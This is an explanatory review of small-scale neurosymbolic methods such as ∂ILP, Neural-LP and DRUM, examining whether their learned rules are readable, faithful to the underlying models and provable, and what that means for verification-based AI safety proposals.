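# What small-scale neurosymbolic methods teach about verifiable and interpretable AI

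## Learned logic and the hope of checkable AI

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic logic. A neural network can learn from noisy examples, but it stores what it learns in tables of numbers too large for anyone to read. A logic program is a list of if-then rules. People can read it and a computer can work out its consequences exactly, but someone has to write it first. Starting around 2016, several groups tried to get the advantages of both by learning the rules with gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections that also trains neural networks.

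Evans and Grefenstette (2017), two DeepMind researchers, wrote in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* that people can inspect, understand and verify a learned logic program. Similar expectations appear in surveys of the field. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI*, credit learned rules with transparency and comprehensibility because humans can inspect them. Researchers who worry about AI safety have good reason to want such software, and several of their proposals rely on symbolic components, extracted rules or logical guarantees. But a system can be open to inspection, understanding or verification without being open to the other two.

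### Facts, rules and forward chaining

A predicate is a named property or relation, such as edge(X,Y), that is true or false of particular things. A constant is the name of one particular thing. By convention constants take lower-case letters, and capital letters are variables, which stand for any constant. A rule is an if-then statement whose conclusion holds whenever all its conditions hold. Programmers write the conclusion first and read the arrow as "if". Evans and Grefenstette use this small program:

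```
edge(a,b)    edge(b,c)    edge(c,a)

connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Y)
connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z), connected(Z,Y)
```

The three facts describe three points in a ring, with a one-way arrow from each to the next. A computer can find what follows from them by forward chaining, which means applying every rule to every known fact, adding the conclusions to the known facts, and repeating. The first pass gives connected(a,b), connected(b,c) and connected(c,a). The second combines edge(a,b) with connected(b,c) to give connected(a,c), and derives connected(b,a) and connected(c,b) in the same way. The third pass connects each point to itself. A fourth adds nothing, so the process stops. Forward chaining always stops for Datalog programs like this one, which contain no function symbols (devices for building new names out of old ones), and a person can retrace by hand how the program reached a conclusion.

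Inductive logic programming is the reverse task. The learner gets background facts and positive and negative examples of a target predicate, and has to find rules that derive all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Traditional systems enforce this requirement strictly, so a single mislabelled example makes them reject the intended rules.

### Soft truth values, and the cost of grounding

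Gradient descent adjusts quantities in small steps, so it cannot work directly with values that are only true or false. Differentiable logic therefore allows truth values and rule weights anywhere between 0 and 1. In ∂ILP, Evans and Grefenstette's system, "and" is multiplication, so two conditions with values 0.9 and 0.8 give a conclusion with value 0.72. The system generates many candidate rules from a template and mixes their conclusions in proportion to their weights. It then compares the mixture with the labelled examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A mislabelled example adds some error but no longer rules out the right answer.

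Training produces a weighted mixture, which someone must then convert into a list of discrete rules. Evans and Grefenstette kept every rule whose probability exceeded 0.1, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. A later system, *GLIDR* (2025), came with several extraction methods, none of which worked best for all rules. The rules people read are therefore separate from the trained model, and whether the two behave alike must be tested or proved.

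Before any of this arithmetic can start, most systems need a slot for each fact that might be true. They create these slots by grounding, which means replacing the variables in a rule with every possible combination of constants. The second rule for connected has three variables, so with three constants it has 27 ground versions. According to *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025), nearly all neurosymbolic models define the meaning of their logic through such variable-free statements. The number of ground versions grows quickly, and a three-variable rule over 14,505 constants, the size of one common test set, has about three trillion. Systems can ground selectively, but *Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI* (2025) notes that the usual shortcuts aren't guaranteed to keep the information the reasoning needs.

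In the wider literature, "grounding" also means connecting symbols to things in the world. A labelling function, usually a neural network, does this by determining which predicates hold in a given image, text or sensor reading. For example, a digit classifier given a handwritten 2 might assign 0.8 to the statement "this image is a 2" and divide the rest between 4 and 5. These numbers are the only information about the image that the logic receives.

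### How large the demonstrations were

Researchers have demonstrated differentiable logic on toy induction tasks (which numbers are even, who is whose grandparent), images of handwritten digits, and knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts linking pairs of entities. The graphs in *Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI* have between 104 and 40,943 entities and at most 310,079 facts. When the task is to add up digit images, accuracy can fall sharply as the number of images grows. *CTSketch* (2025) reports that a system called Scallop added four images correctly 88.9% of the time and sixteen images 8.4% of the time, and ran out of time with 64. DeepSoftLog fell from 94.1% to 2.2% and then also ran out of time. IndeCateR, a method based on sampling, did better, with 83.0% at sixteen images and 44.4% at 64, but fell below 1% at 256. For comparison, a classifier that reads single digits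 with 99% accuracy would get sixteen in a row right about 85% of the time.

General-purpose neural models grew by orders of magnitude over the same years, which changed what the small results are worth. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) covers five benchmarks popular in the field, including digit sums, family relations in short texts and questions about pictures of objects. It reports that the advantage of training a specialised perception network over prompting a large general model to do the perception shrinks as the general models grow. The benchmarks may also make the methods look better than they are. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey that started from 172 papers, observes a trend towards synthetic datasets and toy tasks made to suit each new method. Logic learned by gradient descent has stayed small,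 but Marra, Genevès and colleagues warn in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) against concluding that logic as such is confined to small problems. They point out that solvers for logical constraints handle problems with millions of variables, and that today's frontier models already use theorem provers and proof checkers as tools.

Nearly every system faces two difficulties, grounding and the need for a vocabulary, meaning the set of predicates and constants in which its rules and specifications must be written. To learn "even", ∂ILP needed a human to supply the predicates "zero" and "successor". It can invent auxiliary predicates, but only by combining those it already has. *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, 2022) gives the standard motive for learning rules. Writing them by hand requires people who know both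 the subject and formal logic, and such people are scarce. Learning spares those experts from writing the rules, but someone must still choose the vocabulary.

### Three promises that often travel together

The claims people make for learned rules come down to three: that people can read the rules, that the rules describe what the model does, and that somebody has proved a property of the system. An invented case shows how they come apart. A company lets a neural network decide who may enter which room, and the network works from five facts:

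```
member(ana, chemistry)    member(ben, chemistry)    uses(chemistry, lab)
trained(ana, lab)         guest_of(cleo, ana)
```

It admits Ana and Cleo to the lab and keeps Ben out. An engineer who wants to explain this considers three rules:

```
team rule:      may_enter(X,R) ← member(X,T), uses(T,R)
training rule:  may_enter(X,R) ← member(X,T), uses(T,R), trained(X,R)
guest rule:     may_enter(X,R) ← guest_of(X,Y), trained(Y,R)
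```

| May this person enter the lab? | Network | Team rule | Training rule | Training and guest rules together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | no | yes | no | no |
| Cleo | yes | no | no | yes |

Extracted rules are sound if they derive only what the model predicts. The team rule is unsound because it lets Ben in and the network does not. Rules are complete if they derive everything the model predicts. The training rule is incomplete because it does not derive the network's prediction for Cleo. Rules are faithful if they are both sound and complete on every input. *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) defines all these terms over every possible set of facts, so deriving one fact that the model does not predict refutes soundness, and even complete agreement on one set of facts cannot establish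 it.

Fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the extracted rules and the original model agree, is weaker than faithfulness, but experimenters can measure it. On the three questions in the table, the team rule scores one in three and the training rule two in three. The training and guest rules together score 100%, but they may still be unfaithful. For example, the network might add up evidence, so that someone who belongs to two teams that both use the lab gets in without any training. The test would not reveal this because nobody in the five facts belongs to two teams. Wang and colleagues proved that some models of a well-known rule-learning design have no faithful Datalog program, because their predictions depend on how many ways a rule's conditions match the data, while conclusions in plain Datalog depend only on whether they match.

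Papers also use "sound" in another sense. *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics* (2022) calls a rule sound when its conclusion usually holds in the data wherever its conditions do. Soundness in this sense measures how well a rule fits the data, not how well it describes a model. If the company's policy does admit every team member, the team rule describes the policy correctly even though it misdescribes the network.

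Comprehensibility is how well people can understand and use a set of rules. The direct test is to give the rules to volunteers and ask them who gets in. Size is a simpler but rougher measure. The training and guest rules, for example, have five conditions in total. But size leaves out a lot. Renaming guest_of to p17 removes the name's meaning without changing the count. Evans and Grefenstette acknowledge in a footnote that large learned programs with many invented predicates become less readable, though they expect even those to be easier to read than a large array of numbers.

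Proof is separate from both reading and describing. Suppose the company requires that nobody enter the lab without training. Its specification, the formal statement of what the system must or must not do, is that trained(X, lab) holds whenever may_enter(X, lab) does. The training rule satisfies this for every possible set of facts, and the proof takes one line, since trained(X,R) is among the rule's conditions. Yet the network admits Cleo, who has no training. The proof is valid, but it applies to the rule, and the network decides who enters. The proof would carry over to the network if the rule were complete, because the network could then admit nobody whom the rule keeps out. Soundness would not help with this prohibition; it matters for the opposite requirement, that everyone entitled to enter gets in. The proof would also apply if the company replaced the network with the rule.

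### Which safety proposals need which promise

Proposals that put a human auditor in charge need readable rules. Marra and colleagues consider such rules valuable because a person who can trace a prediction back to its symbols can correct it if it is wrong. They add that the trace is faithful to the symbolic step but does not explain how the neural part arrived at its symbols.

Rules extracted from an existing network must also be faithful to it if they are to be treated as an account of it. Wang and colleagues single out safety-critical uses and legal duties to explain decisions as cases where an informal resemblance is not enough. Tena Cucala and colleagues found that earlier work often claimed without justification that extracted rules "explain" a model, and that rules extracted from Neural-LP, an influential learner for knowledge graphs, derived only a fraction of its predictions. *Relational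 Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) reports that relational graph convolutional networks had no sound Datalog rules after ordinary training, even on benchmarks whose data came from simple rules.

A third family of methods depends on proof. It includes shields, which check an agent's proposed action against a specification before the agent takes it, and certificates, which are proofs or other records that a simple program can check, so nobody has to trust whoever produced them. The most ambitious method is Guaranteed Safe AI, whose proponents want a proof relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that the guarantee can hold even if nobody can interpret the AI itself. Readability still matters, however, because people have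 to trust the world model and so ideally should understand it.

Four questions make systems this different comparable:

1. Who chose the vocabulary? A specification can forbid only what its predicates can express. The company's rules have no word for a fire alarm, so no proof about them covers a fire.
2. Who assigns the labels? If a camera decides that the person at the door is Ana, every guarantee about the door depends on the camera. In the digit experiments with ∂ILP the labels came mostly from a classifier that Evans and Grefenstette had trained beforehand and frozen.
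3. What does the check cover? It may cover the rules, the network, a single output or the whole system. Marra and colleagues list it as an open problem when guarantees about the parts extend to the complete system.
4. At what size does it work? A method that handles four digit images may fail at sixteen, and a proof about three people and one room may be out of reach for a hospital.

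## Differentiable inductive logic programming on twenty small tasks

∂ILP is small enough to follow by hand from its input to its finished rules. Evans and Grefenstette released the paper as a preprint in 2017 and published the journal version in 2018. Its appendix works through a problem with four constants, a, b, c and d. A known relation p links a to b, b to c and c to d. The target relation q means "connected" and should hold between two constants whenever a path of p-links leads from the first to the second. Of the sixteen ordered pairs of constants, six are positive examples and ten are negative.

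### From a template to 464 candidate programs

The system searches only for rules that fit templates supplied by a person. Each template sets how many variables the conditions may use beyond those in the conclusion, and whether the conditions may use predicates that the system is still learning. In the appendix, the base template allows no extra variables and only the known relation p. The recursive template allows one extra variable and requires q itself among the conditions. The person also decides how many auxiliary predicates the system may invent (none here) and how many passes of forward chaining it runs (three).

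The system then writes out every rule that fits. Each rule has exactly two conditions and no constants, and no predicate takes more than two arguments. After discarding duplicates, circular rules and rules whose conclusion contains a variable that the conditions lack, the system has 8 base rules and 58 recursive ones. The right answer consists of one from each group:

```
base rule 4:        q(X,Y) ← p(X,Y), p(X,Y)
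recursive rule 16:  q(X,Y) ← p(X,Z), q(Z,Y)
```

The repeated condition in rule 4 is padding to bring the count to two.

A candidate program is a pair of rules, one per template, so there are 8 × 58 = 464 candidates. Each has its own weight in a matrix W with 8 rows and 58 columns. A function called softmax turns the weights into probabilities that add up to 1:

```
probability of pair (j,k) = exp(W[j,k]) / sum of exp(W) over all 464 pairs
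```

Storing one weight per rule, rather than one per pair, would take only 66 weights. Evans and Grefenstette tried this first, but it got stuck on the harder tasks because two rules for the same predicate could overwrite each other's conclusions when the system combined them.

### Three passes of soft forward chaining

In each pass the system applies all 464 pairs to the current truth values. A rule's conclusion gets the product of its two conditions' truth values, and if several choices of Z support the same conclusion, the system takes the largest product. For each pair, it takes the larger of the two rules' results. It then averages the results of all pairs, weighted by their probabilities, and merges this average y with the fact's old value x to get x + y − xy, which stays between 0 and 1.

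Suppose the correct pair has probability 0.6, and ignore what the other 463 contribute. On the first pass, q(a,b), q(b,c) and q(c,d) each get the value 0.6. On the second pass, q(b,d) follows from p(b,c), which is certain, and q(c,d), so it gets 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. On the third pass, q(a,d) follows from p(a,b) and q(b,d), so it gets 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.216.

But q(a,d) is a positive example, so its value should be 1. Training reduces the loss, a measure of error equal to −ln v for a positive example with value v and −ln(1 − v) for a negative one. The loss here is 1.53. If the correct pair had probability 0.9, q(a,d) would reach 0.729 and the loss would fall to 0.32. Gradient descent adjusts the weights 6,000 times to lower the loss, each time using a random sample of the examples. After training, someone reads off the rules above the 0.1 threshold.

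Evans and Grefenstette found that, on data without errors, all the probability ended up on a single solution unless training got stuck. This is the best case for discretization (turning weighted rules into crisp ones), because the weighted model and the printed program then contain the same rules.

### How often it found the right program

The 20 test tasks come from arithmetic, lists, family trees and graphs. Evans and Grefenstette trained the system 200 times on each task, with different random starting weights each time. They counted a run as a success if its mean squared error on new facts was below 0.0001.

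| Share of starts that generalised | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 100% | predecessor, even (by way of odd), less than, list member, son, husband, relatedness, father, undirected edge, connectedness, cyclic |
| 92.5% to 96.5% | list length, grandparent, two children, graph colouring |
| 70% | uncle |
| 50.5% | adjacent to a red node |
| 48.5% | even (by steps of two, "even/succ2") |
| 14% | Buzz (divisible by 5) |
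| 10% | Fizz (divisible by 3) |

For Buzz their discussion gives 30%, against 14% in the table of results.

The low success rates matter less because one can train many times and keep the run with the lowest training loss. If each run has a 10% chance of success, a hundred runs will all fail about 0.003% of the time. Choosing a run by its training loss would normally risk overfitting, but Evans and Grefenstette argue that it is safe here because the system can express only general rules and so cannot memorise particular numbers.

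The solution for Fizz supports them. With the target predicate written as fizz, and succ(X,Y) meaning that Y comes right after X, it reads:

```
fizz(X)    ← zero(X)
fizz(X)    ← fizz(Y), pred1(Y,X)
pred1(X,Y) ← succ(X,Z), pred2(Z,Y)
pred2(X,Y) ← succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y)
```

Training used the numbers 0 to 6 and validation used 7, 8 and 9, which is a very weak test of divisibility. The learned program is stronger evidence. Under its rules, zero satisfies fizz, adding three to any number that satisfies fizz gives another, and no other numbers satisfy it, so the rules are correct for numbers of any size. Anyone can check this proof in a minute, and no number of test cases could replace it. People hoped to get this kind of proof from learned logic.

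Evans and Grefenstette supplied part of the solutions to Fizz and Buzz. Their template for Fizz allowed two auxiliary predicates, the number a solution needs. For Buzz, they provided the results of the Fizz run as background facts, so the system already had "add three" and "add two" and only had to combine them into "add five". They call the need for templates the key weakness of existing inductive logic programming systems, including their own. They also tried replacing handmade templates with an automatic search through progressively larger ones, which took a large cluster of machines.

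Metagol, a leading symbolic learner of the time, solved 17 of the 20 tasks within the same 24-hour limit. It failed on relatedness, connectedness and cyclic because it went into infinite loops. ∂ILP solved all 20 from at least some starting points, but the two results are only roughly comparable. Metagol's templates provide more information about the solution, since they specify exactly how the variables and the recursion fit together. But Metagol can also handle problems that ∂ILP could not, including a chess strategy task that needs predicates with three arguments.

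### Wrong labels

∂ILP's clearest advantage over symbolic learners is its tolerance of mislabelled examples, though this depends heavily on the task. Evans and Grefenstette swapped a share of the positive and negative examples in six tasks and kept the wrong labels fixed throughout training. With 10% swapped, the test error was zero to three decimal places on four tasks, 0.005 on *connectedness* and 0.065 on *son*. With 20% swapped, it ranged from 0.005 on *less than* to 0.171 on *son*. With 30% swapped, it was still below 0.04 on *list member* and *undirected edge*, but it reached 0.425 on *predecessor* and 0.400 on *son*, which is worse than the 0.25 a system would get by answering 0.5 to every question.

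They also tracked entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the candidate rules. In some tasks, entropy fell as the share of wrong labels approached 100%. If someone swaps all the labels for "even", the system learns a rule for "odd" with zero entropy. A clear, readable rule therefore shows that training has settled, but it is not evidence that the labels were right.

### What the method costs in memory

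Evans and Grefenstette give a formula for the numbers that the system must hold in memory. Let n be the number of possible facts, C the number of constants, t the number of passes, and S the number of rule pairs summed over the learned predicates:

```
conclusions of all rule pairs:   2 × n × t × S
intermediate products:           3 × n × C × S
```

The worked example has two predicates, so n is at most 2 × 4² + 1 = 33. The added 1 counts a dummy fact that is always false. With t = 3 and S = 464, the conclusions take up 91,872 numbers and the intermediate products take up 183,744.

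With 1,000 constants and the same two templates, n rises to 2,000,001. The conclusions then take about 5.6 billion numbers and the intermediate products about 2.8 trillion. At four bytes per number, that is around 11 terabytes to train the same 464 weights. The products grow with the cube of the number of constants because the system must try every pair (X,Y) with every Z. This growth from grounding is why Evans and Grefenstette stopped at predicates with two arguments and left out the larger standard datasets. The formula describes what their implementation stores, not the minimum the learning problem requires, so later systems had plenty of room to improve.

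### Reading the programs

Most of the printed solutions are short and clean, and several are what a textbook would give, but they are still easy to misread, even for the system's designers. Evans and Grefenstette explain pred1(X,Y) in the four-rule Fizz program as "X is three greater than Y". This is backwards, because succ(0,1) holds, so Y is the larger number. The mistake doesn't affect their results.

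The program for "son" raises a subtler problem:

```
son(X,Y) ← father(Y,X), pred1(X)
pred1(X) ← brother(X,Y)
pred1(X) ← father(X,Y)
```

Evans and Grefenstette describe pred1 as the property of being male, but under the rules X satisfies it only by being somebody's brother or father. A boy with no siblings or children does not, so the program would not recognise him as his father's son. Readers can find this mistake by checking the rules, which counts in favour of readable rules, but they will miss it if they read only the label "male". The system supplies only the names pred1 and pred2, so readers have to come up with a meaning and may read too much into them. Evans and Grefenstette caution that large programs with many invented predicates become less readable. This seems, if anything, too mild, since the difficulty already appears with three rules.

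### Tests on people

A few researchers have tested whether people in general can use such programs. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) borrowed their method from schoolchildren's reading tests. Participants study a program briefly and then answer questions about what follows from it, and the average share of correct answers measures comprehensibility. One of their test items has the same structure as ∂ILP's solution for "grandparent". In it, p1 holds between a father or mother and their child, and p holds between two people connected by a chain of two p1 links. The facts are that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, and the question is whether p holds between John and Harry. It does, because John is Harry's grandfather. In one experiment, the researchers compared programs with and without invented predicates and found that comprehension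 depended on whether the program contained anonymous names like p1, as well as on its complexity. This matters for ∂ILP because all its invented predicates are anonymous.

Their other experiment used a standard that the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988. A learning program is "ultra-strong" if it can teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than people who study only the examples. Participants could not work out a relational concept from examples alone, but they could apply it correctly when given the definition that Metagol had learned. It seems that people can easily use some concepts that they would struggle to discover. This result is the best experimental evidence that learned rules can help people.

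Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) reported a less welcome result in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*. They taught people the Island Game, which has nine territories on three islands. A player wins by controlling a whole island or three copies of the same resource. The winning lines match those of noughts and crosses, but the layout hides them. They chose this game because they expected fewer people to draw on experience of noughts and crosses, which would leave more room for improvement. Each participant chose moves in 15 positions, trained on 9 more, and then faced rotated and flipped versions of the original 15. The positions were divided equally between wins in one, two and three moves. During training, the control group learned only which moves were right. The other group also saw explanations in words and pictures, generated from rules that a program called MIPlain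 had learned.

Ai and colleagues defined the effect of an explanation as the accuracy of people who had seen it minus the accuracy of people who had taught themselves. People played significantly better than the self-taught group after seeing some rules and significantly worse after seeing others, although the rules were logically correct and the training data contained no errors.

They explain the difference by a "cognitive window" with two limits. One concerns learning the rules. If a learner has m rule patterns, each with at most j conditions, and p predicate names, then the number of possible programs with n rules is

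```
mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)
```

With MIPlain's four patterns of at most two conditions and, say, five predicate names, each additional rule multiplies the number of possibilities by 4 × 5³ = 500. Ai and colleagues expect explanations to do harm once this number passes some limit, which differs between groups of people. They also count the symbols a person would have to keep track of while applying an explanation to a position, and expect no benefit unless applying it takes less effort than solving the problem from the bare rules of the game.

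MIPlain's strategies quickly become harder to follow as the number of moves needed to win grows. A player can win in two moves by making a move that leaves them with two pairs and their opponent with none, where a pair is two marks in a line whose third place is empty. This strategy takes two rules. The strategy for winning in three takes five more, and the player has to imagine a reply that breaks up a pair and still leaves a win in two. Even the two-move strategy depends on the predicate number_of_pairs, which the experimenters supplied. MIGO, an earlier program that was given only the means to make a legal move and recognise a win, learned strategies that took more effort to apply in two- and three-move positions. So MIPlain's rules were readable partly because of the vocabulary the experimenters chose.

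The window is a conjecture, and the people who proposed it tested it themselves, on two games with the same underlying structure. An auditor also needs to predict when a system will go wrong, which isn't quite the same as playing better. Still, the finding of harm should worry anyone who assumes a correct rule is at worst useless. Ai and colleagues recall a similar, older example, in which chess experts struggled to understand decision trees that a program had learned for endgames. The trees were too complex, even though people had carefully selected the board features.

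Presentation can somewhat improve people's understanding. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) reports that people understood more when they learned the concepts in order of increasing complexity. Muggleton and colleagues also cite a study in which people described classes about three times more accurately from unordered sets of rules than from ordered lists.

### What a 2026 successor changed

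Later systems tried to reduce memory use and reliance on templates. *ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) presents a recent one, the Attention-based Neuro-symbolic Differentiable Rule Extractor, which is designed to work without candidate rules. It starts from a list of candidate conditions, each of which a rule can include as it stands, include negated, or leave out. With ten conditions, a rule can take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 forms, but ANDRE represents them all with 30 weights, three per condition. ∂ILP would need a separate weight for every combination it considered.

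ANDRE also computes "and" with a weighted average instead of multiplication. The average gives the smallest values the most weight, so the result stays close to the minimum. If ten conditions each have the value 0.9, the average is 0.9, while the product is only 0.35. With more conditions, the product shrinks towards zero, and so does the training signal. The product is correct if the values are independent probabilities, but Sharifi and colleagues regard it as inaccurate for uncertain data. The effect on training is a stronger reason to replace the product, though the evidence from ∂ILP is mixed. When Evans and Grefenstette tried the exact minimum, success on even/succ2 fell from 48.5% to 28%, while on Buzz it rose from 14% to 35%.

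Sharifi and colleagues report that ANDRE predicts as well as or better than earlier systems on the classical tasks, large knowledge bases and synthetic data. They also report that it recovers correct rules much more reliably than other differentiable learners when some labels are wrong. They add penalties during training that push each weight towards a definite choice and keep the variables properly connected, so that anyone can extract the rules.

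ANDRE receives each training example as a row of truth values, one for each candidate condition, together with a yes-or-no label. Someone still has to choose the candidates beforehand, and another process has to work out how true each one is. In the rule space that Sharifi and colleagues define, a rule can only combine conditions from that list. ∂ILP could build "three greater than" from "comes right after", whereas ANDRE would need "three greater than" as an input.

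## Rules extracted from knowledge-graph models

∂ILP runs out of memory because it keeps a truth value for every fact that might hold. Neural-LP, which appeared in the same year, answers one question at a time, so it can learn from knowledge graphs with tens of thousands of entities. Such graphs are incomplete, and the usual task is to predict the missing facts. *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017) argues for using rules in this task partly because people can interpret them.

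A second advantage, which is easier to measure, is that rules can apply to entities absent from the training data. A rule about offices and countries mentions no particular company, so it still works when someone adds a new company to the graph. Yang and colleagues tested this by removing from the training data every fact that shared an entity with the test questions. On FB15K, a graph of general facts with 14,951 entities, Neural-LP ranked the right answer in its top ten 73.28% of the time. TransE, which learns a separate list of numbers for each entity, did so 0.48% of the time.

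### Following links by multiplying tables

Neural-LP represents each relation as a table of zeros and ones, with a row and a column for every entity. A 1 means that the relation holds from the row's entity to the column's. Take four entities and the facts edge(a,b), edge(a,c), edge(b,d) and edge(c,d):

```
edge    a  b  c  d
  a     0  1  1  0
  b     0  0  0  1
  c     0  0  0  1
  d     0  0  0  0

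start at a:        (1, 0, 0, 0)
after one step:    (0, 1, 1, 0)
after two steps:   (0, 0, 0, 2)
```

To find where the edges from a lead, the system starts with a row of numbers that has a 1 for a and zeros elsewhere, and multiplies it by the table. The result has a 1 for b and a 1 for c. Multiplying again gives a 2 for d, because one path reaches d through b and another through c.

Each multiplication corresponds to one condition in a chain rule, in which every condition starts from the entity where the previous one ended:

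```
linked(X,Z) ← edge(X,Y), edge(Y,Z)
```

Neural-LP learns which relations to follow by multiplying at each step by a weighted mixture of all the tables. A graph with 237 relations has 237² = 56,169 possible chains of two, far too many to learn a separate weight for each from the examples of a typical relation. Mixing the tables step by step takes only 2 × 237 = 474 weights. A recurrent neural network, which works through a sequence one step at a time, produces these weights. It also produces a second set that lets each step use the result of any earlier one, so that shorter chains count too.

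This takes little computation and memory because the system needs only one number per entity at each step and stores only the entries equal to 1 in each table. For WN18, a graph of relations between words, it needs 40,943 numbers per step rather than one for each of the about 1.7 billion pairs of entities. The tradeoff is that Neural-LP can learn only chains of two-place relations.

When several values of the middle variable support the same conclusion, multiplying tables adds their scores, whereas ∂ILP takes the largest. This difference determines whether the trained model can be written as ordinary rules.

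### From weights to printed rules

To print a rule, Yang and colleagues multiply the weights along its chain, which gives the rule's confidence. Anyone who wants a short list then keeps the rules above some threshold, and other rule learners use similar cut-offs. Here are two of the rules that Neural-LP learned about where people married:

```
1.00   marriage_location(C,A) ← nationality(C,B), contains(B,A)
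0.35   marriage_location(B,A) ← nationality(B,A)
```

Read as logic, the first rule means that everybody married in every town of their own country. The top rule for each relation always gets a confidence of 1.00, however weak it is, because Yang and colleagues divide each confidence by the largest one for that relation. In their system the rules only have to rank possible answers, and for that purpose it is reasonable to score a town in the right country above a town elsewhere. They deliberately kept the weights instead of rounding them to a single crisp rule. The problem arises when someone treats the printed list as a logic program.

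Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019), in *DRUM*, found a fault in the confidences themselves. Suppose that a model has to learn two correct rules for "uncle":

```
uncle(X,Y) ← brother(X,Z), mother(Z,Y)
uncle(X,Y) ← husband(X,Z), aunt(Z,Y)
```

To represent the two correct rules for "uncle", "brother, then mother" and "husband, then aunt", the first step must put weight on "brother" and "husband", and the second on "mother" and "aunt". If all four weights are 0.5, both rules have confidence 0.25. The chain "husband, then mother" also has confidence 0.25, but it wrongly identifies a married father as his children's uncle. Changing the weights doesn't help much, because the product of the two wrong rules' confidences always equals the product of the two correct rules' confidences. At least one wrong rule therefore scores at least as high as the weaker correct one. Sadeghian and colleagues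 proved a general version of this for chains of the maximum length.

Their system, DRUM, adds together several models of this kind, each with its own weights so it can specialise. With enough of them, it can represent any set of chain rules without the unwanted mixtures. To see whether this improved the rules, Sadeghian and colleagues gave two computer science students each system's rules for family relations, sorted by confidence. Without knowing which system had produced which list, the students had to find the first rule in each that they thought was wrong.

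| Correct rules before the first error | Neural-LP | DRUM |
|---|---|---|
| father | 2 | 5 |
| sister | 3 | 10 |
| uncle | 6 | 6 |

This is a very small test, and its material is unusually easy because everyone is familiar with family relations such as "uncle". Even a rule that DRUM ranks highly can be wrong. One of its top three rules for "brother" infers that C is A's brother whenever nephew(A,B) and nephew(C,B) both hold. If nephew(A,B) means that A is B's nephew, the rule fails when A and C are cousins. If it means that A has a nephew called B, the rule fails when one of them is B's father's sister and the other is B's mother's brother.

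The more basic limit is that the students judged whether the rules were true of families and had no way to judge whether the rules described what the model did.

### One path or two

Tena Cucala and colleagues settled part of this second question with an example small enough to check by hand. In their formulation, Neural-LP predicts a fact when the fact's score exceeds a threshold. In the example, the rule for linked(X,Z) above has a weight of 0.5, every other rule has a weight of zero, and the threshold is 0.75.

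| Facts in the graph | Paths from a to d | Score of linked(a,d) | Predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| edge(a,b), edge(b,d) | 1 | 0.5 | no |
| the same, plus edge(a,c), edge(c,d) | 2 | 1.0 | yes |

No Datalog program behaves like this, because any program that derives linked(a,d) from the larger graph also derives it from the smaller one, where the model does not predict it. We can assume that the program doesn't mention c, since we can always choose a name that it doesn't contain. Renaming c to b throughout the larger graph makes the two new facts copies of the two old ones, which leaves the smaller graph. Every step of the derivation still works after the renaming, because a plain Datalog rule requires that its conditions hold, but not that its variables stand for different things.

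No extraction method will find a faithful Datalog program for this model, because the model counts paths, which plain Datalog cannot do.

Soundness is easier to guarantee, because every printed rule is sound if people print only rules whose confidence exceeds the model's own prediction threshold. A fact's score is a sum of non-negative contributions, so if one rule's contribution exceeds the threshold, the total does too. A lower cut-off removes this guarantee. In the example, printing the rule with weight 0.5 would add linked(a,d) to the smaller graph.

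Completeness can fail even without counting. Three different rules with weights of 0.3 might together give a fact a score of 0.9, yet none of them would appear on the printed list. A longer Datalog rule with the conditions of all three could describe this case, but the extraction method processes each chain separately and never builds this combined rule.

### How many predictions the rules leave out

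Tena Cucala and colleagues measured how common these failures are on twelve benchmark sets, four from each of the graphs FB15K-237 and NELL-995, which hold general facts, and WN18RR, which holds relations between words. They set the cut-off for rules equal to the prediction threshold, which gives the longest list of rules guaranteed to be sound. On FB15K-237 and NELL-995, the extracted rules often derived less than 3% of the facts that the model predicted. On WN18RR, they typically derived between 5% and 30%.

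The share of predictions that the rules derive depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.01, the rules derived between 0.09% and 0.21% of the predictions on the four FB15K-237 sets, and at 0.5 they derived 0.0% on all twelve sets. This is largely because these models used chains of up to three relations, for which a rule's confidence is a product of seven weights. The weights are typically below 0.5, and 0.5⁷ is about 0.008, so few rules can exceed 0.01 on their own. Any prediction that the rules miss must come from smaller contributions that add up.

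DRUM did no better. When Wang and colleagues extracted its rules by the standard method at four thresholds, the rules derived less than 7% of its predictions on every benchmark set, so someone who asks why DRUM predicted a particular fact will usually find no extracted rule that derives it.

The rules extracted from Neural-LP and DRUM at a safe threshold are sound but badly incomplete, which limits their use for safety. They can show that a model will always make certain predictions, but not that it will never make a particular one, because, as with the company lab, a proof that something never happens carries over to the model only if the rules are complete.

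### What exact rules cost

Tena Cucala and colleagues also proposed a repair, max-Neural-LP, which replaces every sum in the model with a maximum. A fact then gets the score of the best rule that supports it, however many paths lead to it. The old extraction method then gives a faithful program for any dataset, as long as the two thresholds are equal.

The loss of accuracy was negligible. On all four FB15K-237 sets, max-Neural-LP had a higher F1 score, a measure that combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of right answers found. The gains ranged from 0.4 points (23.1 to 23.5) to 5 points (38.9 to 43.9). So on these benchmarks, the ability to count, which made the original model impossible to describe, contributed little to accuracy.

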